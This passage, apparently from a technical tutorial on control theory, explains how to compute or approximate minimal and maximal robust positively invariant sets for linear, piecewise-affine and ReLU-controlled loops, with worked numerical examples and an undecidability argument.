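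If the loop is nilpotent, with Aᵏ = 0, each disturbance has no effect on the state after k steps. For example, A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] gives A² = 0, so R∞ = W + AW. If W is the square |w₁| ≤ 0.1, |w₂| ≤ 0.1, the minimal set is the rectangle |x₁| ≤ 0.2, |x₂| ≤ 0.1. A designer can sometimes choose a feedback gain that makes the loop nilpotent, but most gains leave at least one nonzero eigenvalue, and the effect of a disturbance then generally never reaches exactly zero.

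Cutting the sum off after s terms gives a set Rₛ that is too small. Unless the sum has ended, one step of the loop takes Rₛ to the strictly larger set Rₛ₊₁, so Rₛ is not RPI. In the scalar loop, R₃ = [−0.35, 0.35], and a disturbance of 0.2 moves the state 0.35 to 0.375. The unfinished iterates of the backward recursion, by contrast, were too large.

### Inflating a truncated sum

Raković, Kerrigan and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set*, repair the truncated sum by enlarging it slightly. Let W be convex, with the origin in its interior. Because AˢW shrinks toward the origin as s grows, some s satisfies

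AˢW ⊆ αW for some α with 0 ≤ α < 1.

Then the set S = Rₛ / (1 − α) is RPI and contains R∞.

The proof applies one step of the loop to S. By linearity, A acts on each term of the sum separately and commutes with the scaling, so

AS + W = (AW + … + Aˢ⁻¹W + AˢW) / (1 − α) + W.

Replacing AˢW with the larger set αW leaves two multiples of W, α/(1 − α) · W and W itself, which sum to W/(1 − α) because W is convex. The right-hand side is now (W + AW + … + Aˢ⁻¹W) / (1 − α), which is S. So AS + W ⊆ S, and since S is closed, it contains R∞.

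Convexity is needed because aW + bW can be larger than (a + b)W when W is not convex. Suppose the disturbance in x+ = 0.5x + w can only be −1, 0 or 1. Then AW = 0.5W, so s = 1 and α = 0.5 meet the condition, and the formula gives S = {−2, 0, 2}. But the loop can move from 2 to 1, which is not in S. The true minimal set is the whole interval [−2, 2]. Replacing W by its convex hull avoids the problem, but it also allows disturbances that never occur. There is no similarly easy fix when the loop is nonlinear. With a neural controller, the first step of the proof already fails, because f(x + y) generally differs from f(x) + f(y).

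The formula is exact if AˢW = αW, because each block of s terms is then α times the previous one and the geometric series sums to Rₛ/(1 − α). The scalar loop satisfies this condition with s = 1 and α = 0.5, which gives W/(1 − 0.5) = [−0.4, 0.4].

The sum in the formula must end at Aˢ⁻¹W. Both *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020) and Silvestre's *Closed-form Approximations for the Minimal Robust Positively Invariant Set* include an extra term AˢW, and the resulting set can fail to be invariant. For example, if A = [[0, 2], [0.25, 0]] and W is the square with |w₁| ≤ 1 and |w₂| ≤ 1, then A² is half the identity, so s = 2 and α = 0.5. The two-term sum gives the box |x₁| ≤ 6, |x₂| ≤ 2.5, which is exactly R∞. The three-term sum gives |x₁| ≤ 7, |x₂| ≤ 3.5, but from the state (0, 3.5) in this box the loop can move to x₁ = 8, which is outside it.

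### A two-dimensional example

Let A = [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0.5]] and let W again be the square with |w₁| ≤ 1 and |w₂| ≤ 1. The powers of A are

Aˢ = 2⁻ˢ · [[1, s], [0, 1]].

The first coordinate of Aˢw is 2⁻ˢ(w₁ + s·w₂), which is at most (1 + s)/2ˢ, and the second is at most 1/2ˢ. The smallest valid α is therefore (1 + s)/2ˢ. At s = 1 it equals 1, which is not allowed. Although both eigenvalues are 0.5, one step is not enough to map the square into a smaller copy of itself, because the second coordinate feeds into the first.

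| s | α | Factor 1/(1 − α) | Edges of S | Largest x₁ in S | Largest x₂ in S | Excess area over R∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 560% |
| 4 | 0.313 | 1.45 | 10 | 4.73 | 2.73 | 64% |
| 6 | 0.109 | 1.12 | 14 | 4.21 | 2.21 | 17% |
| 8 | 0.035 | 1.04 | 18 | 4.06 | 2.06 | 5% |
| R∞ | | | infinitely many | 4 | 2 | 0 |

In the kth term, the vertical sides of W become segments in the direction (k, 1). No two of these directions are parallel, so each further term adds two edges. R∞ is therefore not a polygon, and no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly. We can still compute its extent in any direction by summing a series.

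Since Rₛ ⊆ R∞ ⊆ Rₛ/(1 − α), the inflation factor bounds the relative error in every direction. The bound is conservative because part of the inflation replaces the terms missing from Rₛ. At s = 4 the factor is 1.45, but S is only 18% too long along x₁ and 36% too long along x₂.

### Choosing the accuracy in advance

S is the sum of Rₛ and α/(1 − α) · Rₛ. If M(s) is the largest coordinate of any point in Rₛ, then S exceeds R∞ by at most αM(s)/(1 − α) in each coordinate. Kouramas, Raković and colleagues use this bound in *On the Minimal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* to reach any desired accuracy ε. Their algorithm, stated for a family of matrices, increases s by one, computes the smallest valid α, and repeats until α ≤ ε/(ε + M(s)).

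The algorithm can run these tests without computing the set Rₛ. It finds α and M(s) by maximizing linear functions over W, and each maximization is a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. If W is a box, α and M(s) have closed formulas. The algorithm forms the Minkowski sum only after the test succeeds.

In the two-dimensional example, the algorithm stops at s = 9 for ε = 0.1 and at s = 17 for ε = 0.001. The eight extra terms make the guarantee a hundred times tighter, and the polygon grows from 20 edges to 36. Slower loops need more computation. Trodden ran the method with ε = 10⁻⁴ on a two-state plant with two feedback gains. With the more aggressive gain, it solved 369 linear programs in 2.9 seconds and produced a polygon with 48 edges. With the gentler gain, it solved 3,250 in 25 seconds and produced one with 172 edges.

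Silvestre avoids the search by adding a ball to a truncated sum, large enough to cover all the missing terms. This gives a closed formula for a set that contains R∞, so if the set fits inside X, R∞ does too. But the set need not be RPI. For the matrix [[0, 2], [0.25, 0]], keeping two terms means adding a disc of radius 4.24. The resulting set reaches only 7.24 along x₁, but some of its states can move to almost 12 along x₁ in one step.

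### One linear program for a fixed shape

In Trodden's method, the user first chooses r face directions, the rows of a matrix P. The method then finds offsets q such that {x : Px ≤ q} is the smallest RPI polytope with faces in those directions.

For face i, let cᵢ(q) be the largest value of PᵢAx over the polytope, and let dᵢ be the largest value of Pᵢw over W. If every face touches the polytope, invariance means cᵢ(q) + dᵢ ≤ qᵢ for all i. Minimizing q under this condition is not a linear program, because cᵢ(q) is itself a maximum over a polytope that depends on q. Rewriting the condition with multipliers does not give a linear program either, because the multipliers then multiply the unknown q, as Houska and colleagues explain.

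Trodden's program maximizes instead:

maximize q₁ + … + qᵣ subject to qᵢ ≤ PᵢAξⁱ + dᵢ and Pξⁱ ≤ q for every i.

Each constraint requires only one point ξⁱ of the polytope whose successors reach as far as face i, which is a linear condition. Trodden computes the dᵢ in the same program. The scalar loop shows why the largest solution is the right one. An interval of half-width q is invariant if q ≥ 0.5q + 0.2, so the smallest invariant interval has q = 0.4, which is also the largest solution of the reversed inequality q ≤ 0.5q + 0.2.

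The same happens in higher dimensions. Let q\* satisfy cᵢ(q\*) + dᵢ = qᵢ\* on every face, and suppose some feasible q exceeds q\* somewhere. We can scale q down until it just fits within q\*, touching it at one face. This scales down cᵢ but leaves dᵢ unchanged, so the successors of the shrunken polytope reach strictly beyond that face. This is a contradiction, because they cannot reach further than the successors of the larger polytope q\*, which stop exactly at the face. Trodden uses this scaling argument to prove that q\* is unique.

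For the matrix [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0.5]], horizontal and vertical faces give the box |x₁| ≤ 4, |x₂| ≤ 2. Its area exceeds that of R∞ by 20%, which is less than the excess for the ten-sided polygon from s = 4. Adding two faces with normals ±(1, −1) gives the constraint |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 4, which cuts off two corners and reduces the excess to 5%. The inflated sum needs 18 edges for an excess that small.

The method gives no control over the error. Its answer is optimal for the chosen face directions but need not be close to R∞, and for some directions there is no answer. For example, a loop that rotates the state by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.9 is stable, but no box with horizontal and vertical sides is invariant, because each step carries the corners of a square 27% beyond its sides. The linear program is then unbounded, so the user can tell that other faces are needed.

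In return, the method is fast, taking 0.019 seconds with 48 faces and 0.30 seconds with 172, the same numbers of faces as in Trodden's two comparisons. It also suits disturbance bounds that change during operation. After enlarging W, Trodden kept the 48 old face directions and solved for new offsets in 0.03 seconds. The result looked the same as a fresh approximation with ε = 10⁻⁴.

Good face directions are harder to find in higher dimensions, and the number of faces needed for a given accuracy generally grows exponentially with dimension. In the tests of *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes*, Trodden's program became impractical beyond six states. The paper replaces the faces with a fixed list of line segments, whose Minkowski sum is a polytope called a zonotope, and chooses their lengths with a single linear program. This method scaled better than Trodden's. The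 inflated sum took even less computation when W was a zonotope, because maximizing a linear function over a zonotope takes only arithmetic, but the sets it produced were about ten times as complex.

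## When the backward recursion stops after finitely many steps

For a stable linear loop, the backward recursion usually reaches the maximal RPI set M exactly after a few steps. In the saturating loop with X = [−3, 3], it never stops, because for any number of steps, some trajectory stays in the safe set that long and still leaves later.

### Stable linear loops and the need for a margin

Wang and Axehill trace the systematic theory to Gilbert and Tan, who in 1991 studied linear loops without disturbance, x+ = Ax. Suppose A is stable and X is bounded, with the origin in its interior. The powers of A shrink to zero, so after some number of steps q, every state that started in X is in a ball around the origin that lies inside X. The safety constraint at step q then removes no state, so the incremental stopping test succeeds and the recursion has reached M by step q − 1.

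The safe set X need not be bounded. Gilbert and Tan constrain an output, such as one coordinate of the state, so X may be an infinite strip. If the system is observable, meaning that n successive outputs determine the n state variables, the iterate at step n − 1 is bounded and the argument starts from there.

The origin has to lie in the interior of X. Suppose a loop multiplies x₁ by 0.5 and x₂ by 0.25 at each step, and let X be the part of the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1 where x₂ ≤ x₁, so that the origin is on its boundary. A trajectory from (−a, −1), with a small and positive, is at (−a/2ᵏ, −1/4ᵏ) after k steps, which is in X only if a ≤ 1/2ᵏ. Every such trajectory eventually leaves X, but the time it takes grows without bound as a shrinks, so the recursion never stops, even though every trajectory converges to the origin.

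Kolmanovsky and Gilbert extended the theory of finite determination to loops with disturbances. In their extension, the minimal RPI set R∞ replaces the origin. If X is bounded and R∞ lies inside it, at a positive distance from its boundary, the recursion stops after finitely many steps.

### When the maximal set is nonempty

By the nonemptiness theorem, M is nonempty exactly when R∞ ⊆ X. Wang and Axehill extend this theorem to loops whose matrix may change at every step within a known family. They assume that W is nonempty and bounded, that X is closed, and that the family is uniformly exponentially stable, meaning that there are constants c ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that every product of k matrices from the family has norm at most cρᵏ.

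It is not enough for each matrix in the family to be stable. The matrices [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [2, 0]] each take every state to zero in two steps when applied repeatedly, but alternating them can multiply x₁ by 4 every two steps. X must also be closed. For x+ = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.2, the open interval (−0.4, 0.4) is RPI. If X is that interval, M is nonempty even though X does not contain R∞ = [−0.4, 0.4].

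One can often confirm that M is nonempty without computing R∞. Wang and Axehill take a closed convex set L that contains the origin, such as an ellipsoid, and look for numbers λ < 1 and ν such that every matrix maps L into λL and W lies in νL. The set (ν/(1 − λ))L is then RPI, because one step maps it into (λν/(1 − λ) + ν)L = (ν/(1 − λ))L. If this set lies in X, M contains it.

If M is empty, X is closed and bounded, and f is continuous, then some iterate Xₖ is empty, so the recursion stops after finitely many steps. The iterates are nested closed and bounded sets, so if they were all nonempty they would share a point, which would belong to M. This holds for neural loops too. In the saturating loop with X = [−30, 30] and |w| ≤ 2, for example, X₇ is empty. The result can fail when X is unbounded. Under x+ = x − 1 with X = [0, ∞), every state eventually leaves X, so M is empty, but Xₖ = [k,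 ∞) is never empty.

### A bound on the number of steps

Wang and Axehill also bound the determination index in advance. For a single matrix A and a bounded X, their bound uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| S | a nonempty closed RPI set inside X | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| ε | a distance by which S can grow in every direction and still fit in X | 0.8 |
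| β | the largest distance from a state in X to S | 2.8 |
| c, ρ | constants for which Aᵏ has norm at most cρᵏ for every k | 1 and 0.5 |

Let q be the smallest positive integer that is at least ln(cβ/ε) / ln(1/ρ). Then the recursion reaches M by step q − 1.

The proof compares two trajectories with the same disturbances, one starting at any state x in X and the other at the state of S nearest to x. In a linear loop the disturbances cancel in the difference between the two, which has size at most cρ^q β after q steps, and this is at most ε by the choice of q. The second trajectory is still in S because S is RPI, so the first is within ε of S and therefore in X. The constraint at step q is thus redundant, and the incremental test succeeds. If X is unbounded but some later iterate is bounded, the same argument applies starting from that iterate.

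The example is the loop x+ = −0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1 and X = [−1, 3]. Its minimal RPI set is [−0.2, 0.2], which is 0.8 from the left end of X and 2.8 from the right end. The formula gives ln(3.5)/ln 2 ≈ 1.81, so q = 2 and the bound is one step. A state above 1.8 can move below −1, so X₁ = [−1, 1.8]. From 1.8 the loop moves to between −1 and −0.8, and from −1 to between 0.4 and 0.6, so X₁ is RPI and equals M, and one step is enough.

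S need not be minimal. With S = [−0.5, 0.5], ε and β fall to 0.5 and 2.5, and the bound rises to two steps, so it is still valid but no longer exact.

In higher dimensions, the constant c accounts for loops that stretch some states before shrinking them. Take the earlier loop with A = [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0.5]], |w₁| ≤ 1 and |w₂| ≤ 1, let X be the square |x₁| ≤ 5, |x₂| ≤ 5, and let S be the invariant box |x₁| ≤ 4, |x₂| ≤ 2. If we measure distance by the largest coordinate, ε = 1 and β = 3. The norm of Aᵏ is (1 + k)/2ᵏ, so no c works with ρ = 0.5, although both eigenvalues of A are 0.5. The pair ρ = 0.6 and c = 2.42 works and gives a bound of three steps. The recursion actually stops after two steps, when it has added the constraints |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 8 and |x₁ + 2x₂| ≤ 12.

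The bound can be far too high when the margin ε is small. If we move the left end of X in the scalar example to −0.201, the bound rises to 11 steps, but the recursion still stops after one. In other loops, a smaller margin does make the recursion take more steps. Relaxing the constraint x₂ ≤ x₁ in the earlier two-variable loop to x₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.001 puts the origin inside X, and the recursion then stops after five steps. With a margin of one millionth, it stops after ten. The bound gives 10 and 20 steps for these two cases, twice the true index, but both grow logarithmically as the margin shrinks.

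### Other bounds for linear loops

Nguyen and colleagues look for a step s at which AˢX + Rₛ ⊆ X, where Rₛ is the set of displacements that s disturbances can cause. Every state in X is then back in X at step s, so M = Xₛ₋₁. They also propose a simpler condition, AˢZ ⊆ Z with Z = X ⊖ R∞, but it can stop the recursion too early.

The shortcut fails, for example, when A = [[0.5, 0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]], W is the square |w₁| ≤ 1, |w₂| ≤ 1, and X is the square |x₁| ≤ 5, |x₂| ≤ 5. The minimal RPI set reaches 4 in each coordinate, so Z is the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1. A maps Z into itself, so the shortcut gives s = 1, which would make M = X. But from the corner (5, 5) the loop can move to x₁ = 6. The original condition fails at s = 1 and holds at s = 2. It gives the correct set, X₁, which is X with its four corners cut off. The error arises because adding R∞ to Z gives M in this example, not X.

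Ossareh and Kolmanovsky, in *Complexity bounds for the maximal admissible set of LTI systems with disturbances*, derive a bound that does not require an invariant set. They write a high power of A as a combination of lower powers. For the matrix just used, A³ = 0.5A − 0.5I, where I is the identity. Suppose there is no disturbance and the only constraint is |x₁| ≤ 5. Then x₁ at step 3 is half its value at step 1 minus half its value at step 0, so its magnitude is at most 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. The same identity applies to every later step, so the recursion stops by step 2. In general, it stops by step m if the magnitudes of the coefficients in the expansion of Aᵐ⁺¹ sum to at most 1.

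With a disturbance, the limit on the output at step i must be tightened to some bᵢ to leave room for the disturbances so far, and these limits decrease toward a value b∞. The magnitude of each coefficient is then weighted by bᵢ/b∞. A high enough power of A makes the coefficients arbitrarily small, so the method always succeeds if b∞ is positive.

Ossareh and Kolmanovsky also include a constant command u, which sets where the loop settles. Treated as an extra state variable, u never decays, so the combined loop is no longer stable in the sense used above. For example, if x+ = 0.5x + 0.5u with the constraint |x| ≤ 1, the state converges to u, so any command above 1 eventually violates the constraint. But from x = −1, the command u = 1.002 satisfies it for nine steps, and commands above 1 but closer to it satisfy it for longer. The recursion therefore never stops unless it is altered, which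 Ossareh and Kolmanovsky do by slightly tightening the limit on the steady state.

### A criterion for any loop

The linear proof relies on disturbances cancelling in the difference between two trajectories. In a neural loop they generally do not cancel, but a weaker argument still works:

Let S be an RPI set inside X. If every trajectory that stays in X from step 0 to step q has entered S by step q, then M = Xₖ for k = q.

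To prove this, take a state x in the iterate at step q. Every trajectory from x stays in X through step q, whatever the disturbances. By assumption, it also enters S by step q, and since S is RPI, it stays in S, and hence in X, from then on. So x is in M. The iterate also contains M, so the two are equal. The proof does not use linearity or continuity.

S usually has to be larger than the minimal RPI set, because a trajectory may approach the minimal set without ever entering it. For example, under x+ = 0.5x + w with w held at 0.2, the trajectory starting at 1 approaches 0.4 but never reaches the interval [−0.4, 0.4]. It enters [−0.5, 0.5] after three steps.

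Ossareh and Kolmanovsky's second method is a linear case of the criterion. They use a quadratic Lyapunov function, whose level sets are ellipsoids, to bound the time a trajectory takes to get from an ellipsoid containing the possible initial states into an RPI ellipsoid that satisfies the constraints. In their tests on random systems, such an RPI ellipsoid sometimes did not exist. The method based on powers of A found a bound in every case where the maximal set existed, and its bound was tighter when both methods worked.

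If X and W are closed and bounded and f is continuous, we can prove that the recursion stops without finding q, by showing that no infinite trajectory stays in X while avoiding the interior of S. If no q worked, there would be trajectories of every finite length that stay in X and avoid the interior of S. Some sequence of these trajectories would converge, step by step, to an infinite trajectory that does the same.

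Raković and Villanueva prove finite termination for polynomial loops without disturbance under a stronger condition. They assume that X is closed and bounded, contains an asymptotically stable equilibrium in its interior, and lies within that equilibrium's region of attraction. Every trajectory from X then enters a small invariant neighborhood of the equilibrium, which serves as S. Their condition for stopping also covers continuous ReLU loops, since it does not depend on the loop being polynomial. For example, the saturating loop without disturbance satisfies it for X = [−1.9, 1.9], which lies inside the region of attraction of zero.

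The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the undisturbed two-equilibrium loop on X = [−3, 3], no single region of attraction contains X, but the recursion still stops at step 0 because X is invariant.

States that leave X quickly also do not prevent the recursion from stopping after finitely many steps. Suppose the states between 1.5 and 2.5 are forbidden in the saturating loop, so X consists of [−1.5, 1.5] and [2.5, 3]. The first piece is RPI. Every trajectory that starts in the second piece leaves X, and even under the most favorable disturbances it stays for at most four steps after the start, so the criterion gives q = 5. The recursion finishes sooner because Xₖ keeps only states that are safe under every disturbance. It cuts the second piece to about [2.5, 2.533] at step 1 and removes the rest at step 2.

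### Why the saturating loop runs forever

With X = [−3, 3] and the disturbance held at 0.2, the saturating loop can stay at its unstable equilibrium 1.6 forever. The criterion has to exclude infinite trajectories like this one, which stays in X but never enters the interior of an RPI set, because 1.6 is an endpoint of M. States just above 1.6 leave X, but the closer they start to 1.6, the longer they take, so no iterate equals M.

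Changing X alone is enough to change the outcome. For X = [−a, a] there are three cases:

| Half-width a | Result of the recursion |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.4 | An empty set after finitely many steps |
| From 0.4 to 1.6 | M = X, at step 0 |
| More than 1.6 | M = [−1.6, 1.6], which no iterate reaches |

For example, with X = [−1.5, 1.5], the largest possible successor is 1.5 · 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 1.45, so X is RPI and the recursion stops immediately. With X = [−0.39, 0.39], the half-width falls to 0.38, 0.36, 0.32, 0.24 and 0.08, and the sixth iterate is empty.

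The two-equilibrium loop can fail in the same way. Its recursion stops at step 0 on [−3, 3], but not if states above 1 are unsafe and X = [−3, 1]. The disturbance w = 0.1 creates an unstable equilibrium at −0.2 and can push every state above it out of X, so M = [−3, −0.2]. The right endpoint of the iterates moves from 1 to 0.6, 0.333 and 0.156, and approaches −0.2 without reaching it.

In both loops, the error shrinks by a factor of 1.5 per step, the same factor by which the loop pushes trajectories away from the equilibrium. A strongly unstable equilibrium therefore causes little trouble in practice, because the iterates soon come close to M. If the factor were 1.01, halving the error would take about 70 steps.

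### No algorithm can decide every case

In one dimension we can find such equilibria by hand. In higher dimensions, a PWA loop can behave like a computer program, and no algorithm can predict in general whether a program will halt. *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon, 1994) shows that iterating a piecewise-linear map in two dimensions can carry out any computation, while one-dimensional maps need a more complicated form to do so. *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) introduces control engineers to the complexity theory behind such results.

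A ReLU loop can simulate a counter machine, which has a finite program and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one from a counter, or tests whether a counter is zero. Such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can, if the input is suitably encoded.

The loop stores a counter value a as v = 2⁻ᵃ, which lies between 0 and 1. Adding one to the counter halves v, and subtracting one doubles it. The zero test is ReLU(2v − 1), which equals 1 when the counter is zero and 0 otherwise. Each program line has a coordinate p that is 1 when the line is active and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(v + p − 1) equals v when the line is active and 0 otherwise, so the network can apply the right instruction. One pass through the network performs one step of the machine.

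Let X be the set of states whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1 and whose coordinate for the halting line is at most 0.5. The loop's state leaves X if and only if the machine halts, so the initial state belongs to M if and only if the machine runs forever. No algorithm can decide this for every machine.

No algorithm can decide, for every ReLU loop, whether a given state belongs to M. If the backward recursion always stopped, it would be such an algorithm, because each iterate can be computed exactly when the network has rational weights. So the recursion cannot always stop. If a state is outside M, however, a program can always confirm this by running the recursion until it removes the state.

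The difficulty comes from having no bound on the number of steps. Bournez (2026) shows in *Primitive Recursion without Composition* that fixed ReLU networks can compute exactly the primitive recursive functions if they run for a number of steps given by a primitive recursive function of the input. These are roughly the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of iterations is set before they begin.

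There is also no general test for whether the recursion will stop on a given loop. This follows from a result of Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, who prove that no algorithm can decide whether a continuous PWA loop with three state variables is nilpotent, meaning that some fixed number of steps takes every state to zero.

To connect this with the recursion, take such a loop without disturbance and add a fourth variable y that adds up the size of the state over time:

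y+ = y + |x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃|.

A ReLU network can compute this because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Let X contain all states with y ≤ 1. Then Xₖ contains the states for which y plus the sizes at steps 0 to k − 1 is at most 1. For Xₖ₊₁, the sum also includes the size at step k. Since y can be arbitrarily negative, every x appears in Xₖ with a y that makes the sum for Xₖ exactly 1. Therefore Xₖ₊₁ equals Xₖ only if the size at step k is zero for every initial x. So the recursion stops exactly when the original loop is nilpotent, and a test for stopping would decide nilpotence.

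### What disturbances change

Simulating the counter machine requires unlimited precision, because it involves distinguishing arbitrarily small values, such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹. A disturbance of fixed size on every coordinate makes such values indistinguishable. If the disturbance acts on only some coordinates, the problem remains undecidable, because we can add a disturbed variable that the computation ignores.

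*Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (Asarin and Bouajjani, 2001) studies PWA maps on bounded sets with noise at every step, and counts a state as reachable only if the loop can reach it at every positive noise level, however small. Reachability in this sense is still undecidable in general, but a program can confirm that a state is unreachable at some noise level, whereas without noise it can confirm that a state is reachable by simulating the loop until it gets there.

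For safety, this means that if a state is safe under some small disturbance, a program can eventually confirm it. If arbitrarily small noise does not change what the loop can reach, both kinds of search can be run and one must finish, so the question is decidable. Asarin and Bouajjani note that Henzinger obtained undecidability even with small perturbations by defining them slightly differently.

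A similar argument applies to a disturbance of fixed size. Suppose X is bounded, the loop is a ReLU loop with an affine plant, and W is convex with the origin in its interior. Scaling W up cannot enlarge M, so each state has a critical disturbance size above which it is no longer safe. Above this size, the backward recursion removes the state after finitely many steps. Below it, the state remains safe under slightly larger disturbances, so a check on a sufficiently fine grid can confirm that it is safe. Running the recursion and the grid check in parallel therefore determines whether the state is safe, except when the disturbance is exactly the critical size.

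In the saturating loop with |w| ≤ δ, δ < 0.5 and X = [−3, 3], the maximal RPI set M is |x| ≤ 2(1 − δ). The critical disturbance size is therefore δ = 0.25 for the state 1.5 and the usual δ = 0.2 for the state 1.6. The backward recursion never stops for any δ below 0.5, even though we can decide which states are safe, because the edge of M is an unstable equilibrium inside X that the iterates approach but don't reach in finitely many steps.

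## Exact computation on the affine pieces of a ReLU controller

An affine plant with a ReLU controller is affine on each of finitely many polyhedral regions, so a program can compute every step of the backward recursion exactly, using only linear inequalities. However, the iterates are unions of polytopes, which are harder to shrink by W than a single polytope, and the number of polytopes can grow at every step.

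### One backward step, region by region

Let the loop on region Rᵢ be x+ = Aᵢx + cᵢ + w. To find Pre(S), a program shrinks the target S by W, pulls the result back through each region's affine map, and keeps the part that lies in that region and in X. If the shrunken target is the polytope {y : Gy ≤ g}, the part of Pre(S) in Rᵢ is

{x ∈ Rᵢ ∩ X : GAᵢx ≤ g − Gcᵢ}.

The inequality comes from substituting Aᵢx + cᵢ for y, so computing it does not require inverting Aᵢ. If the shrunken target consists of several polytopes, the program repeats the substitution for every region-polytope pair, and Pre(S) is the union of the results. Vincent and Schwager use the same formula for preimages under a ReLU network.

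For the first step of the saturating loop, the shrunken target is [−2.8, 2.8], and the three regions give:

| Region | Condition | Solution | Part kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 ≤ x ≤ −1 | −2.8 ≤ 1.5x + 1 ≤ 2.8 | −2.533 ≤ x ≤ 1.2 | [−2.533, −1] |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −2.8 ≤ 0.5x ≤ 2.8 | −5.6 ≤ x ≤ 5.6 | [−1, 1] |
| 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 | −2.8 ≤ 1.5x − 1 ≤ 2.8 | −1.2 ≤ x ≤ 2.533 | [1, 2.533] |

Together the parts make up [−2.533, 2.533], the first iterate.

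This step takes less computation with a fixed controller than with a free input, because a free input requires the program to describe states and inputs jointly and then project the input away. That projection is computationally demanding for polytopes. *Invariant Sets for Switched Discrete Time Systems Subject to Bounded Disturbances* (Grieder, Raković and colleagues, 2005) avoids projection in a similar way. In its systems, the controller only chooses among a few affine modes, so the method can pull the target back through each mode separately.

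### Shrinking a union of polytopes

Shrinking a single polytope is easy. Each face moves inward by the farthest a disturbance can push the state across it, and one linear program per face computes that distance.

Shrinking each polytope in a union separately can lose points. The union of [0, 1] and [1, 2] is [0, 2], and shrinking it by W = [−0.2, 0.2] gives [0.2, 1.8]. Shrinking the two pieces separately gives only [0.2, 0.8] and [1.2, 1.8]. The states between 0.8 and 1.2 are missing because a disturbance can push them from one piece into the other, although they stay in the union.

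The lost points can change the final answer. Suppose a program runs the recursion on the saturating loop and shrinks each of the three intervals in the table separately. The next iterate then has a gap between 1.2 and 1.467 on each side of zero. The outer pieces soon become narrower than W and disappear, and the program stops at step 4 with [−1.2, 1.2] instead of [−1.6, 1.6]. This set is RPI, so it is still safe, but it omits a quarter of M. The unfinished iterates also no longer bound M, since the second one omits the safe state 1.3 and includes the unsafe state 2.

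In this example, merging the three intervals before shrinking would solve the problem. In higher dimensions, the union is often nonconvex, so it cannot be merged into one polytope. For example, suppose the union is the L-shaped set formed by [0, 2] × [0, 1] and [0, 1] × [0, 2], and W is the diamond |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ 0.2. The diamond centered at (0.9, 0.9) only touches the inner corner (1, 1), so every disturbance from that point keeps the state in the L. But this diamond fits in neither rectangle, so shrinking the rectangles separately removes the point, even though they overlap.

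The remedy is to work with the complement of S ⊖ W, which consists of the points that some disturbance moves out of S. It is the Minkowski sum of −W, the set of negated disturbances, and the complement of S. The Minkowski sum of −W and a union of pieces is the union of the separate sums, so it can be computed exactly, one piece at a time.

To keep the sets bounded, a program can work inside the convex hull H of S:

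1. Shrink H by W.
2. Find the gaps, which are the parts of H outside S.
3. Add −W to each gap.
4. Remove the enlarged gaps from the shrunken hull.

For S = [0, 1] ∪ [1.5, 3], the hull [0, 3] shrinks to [0.2, 2.8], and the gap (1, 1.5) grows to (0.8, 1.7). Removing the enlarged gap from the shrunken hull leaves [0.2, 0.8] ∪ [1.7, 2.8]. For [0, 1] ∪ [1, 2] there is no gap, so the answer is the shrunken hull [0.2, 1.8].

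Grieder and colleagues call the difference "very complex" for unions. For the details they refer to Kerrigan's thesis and to *Computation of invariant sets for piecewise affine discrete time systems* (Rakovic, Grieder and colleagues, 2004). The 2004 paper gives an algorithm for the maximal robust invariant set of a PWA system with bounded additive disturbances, and conditions under which the computation finishes in finite time. The paper's aim is a controller that drives the state into that set as quickly as possible.

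Vincent and Schwager describe a more general version of the complement method, which also covers non-additive disturbances. For a fixed controller, it starts from all pairs (x, w) of a safe state and a possible disturbance, and removes the pairs whose successor lies in S. The remaining pairs contain every safe state that some disturbance can send outside S, and removing these states from X gives Pre(S). Finding them requires a projection in a space with extra dimensions for w. Vincent and Schwager note that faster algorithms exist when the disturbance is additive.

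One can also run the whole recursion on the unsafe states. Let U₀ be the complement of X, and set

Uₖ₊₁ = U₀ ∪ f⁻¹(Uₖ + (−W)),

where f⁻¹ of a set contains every state that f maps into it. Uₖ is then the complement of Xₖ. Each step uses only sums, preimages and unions, all of which work piece by piece. In the saturating loop, U₀ is |x| > 3. Adding −W gives |x| > 2.8, and pulling back gives |x| > 2.533. Set differences are still necessary for the stopping test, which has to show that the new unsafe set adds nothing to the old one.

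### How the pieces multiply

Every operation in the backward step turns finitely many polytopes into finitely many polytopes, so if X is a polytope, each iterate is a finite union of polytopes. The iterates can lose convexity because different regions have different maps. A convex target has a convex preimage in each region, but the union of these preimages need not be convex or even connected. In the loop with slopes 3 and −3, whose maximal set is the Cantor set, every step doubles the number of intervals even though there are only two regions.

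With r regions and a shrunken target of p polytopes, one step produces at most rp pieces, so k steps starting from a single polytope could produce rᵏ. The true number is usually far smaller, because a region and a polytope produce a piece only if the region's image meets that polytope. If a program shrinks the iterates of the saturating loop correctly but keeps the old dividing points between pieces, it stores 3 intervals after one step, 5 after two and never more than 9, because shrinking also removes some of the outermost pieces. After ten steps it stores 7, compared with a bound of 59,049. These 7 together form a single interval, so storing one would be enough.

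Set differences add to the number of polytopes. Removing a polytope with m faces from another leaves up to m pieces, and the next removal can cut each of those again.

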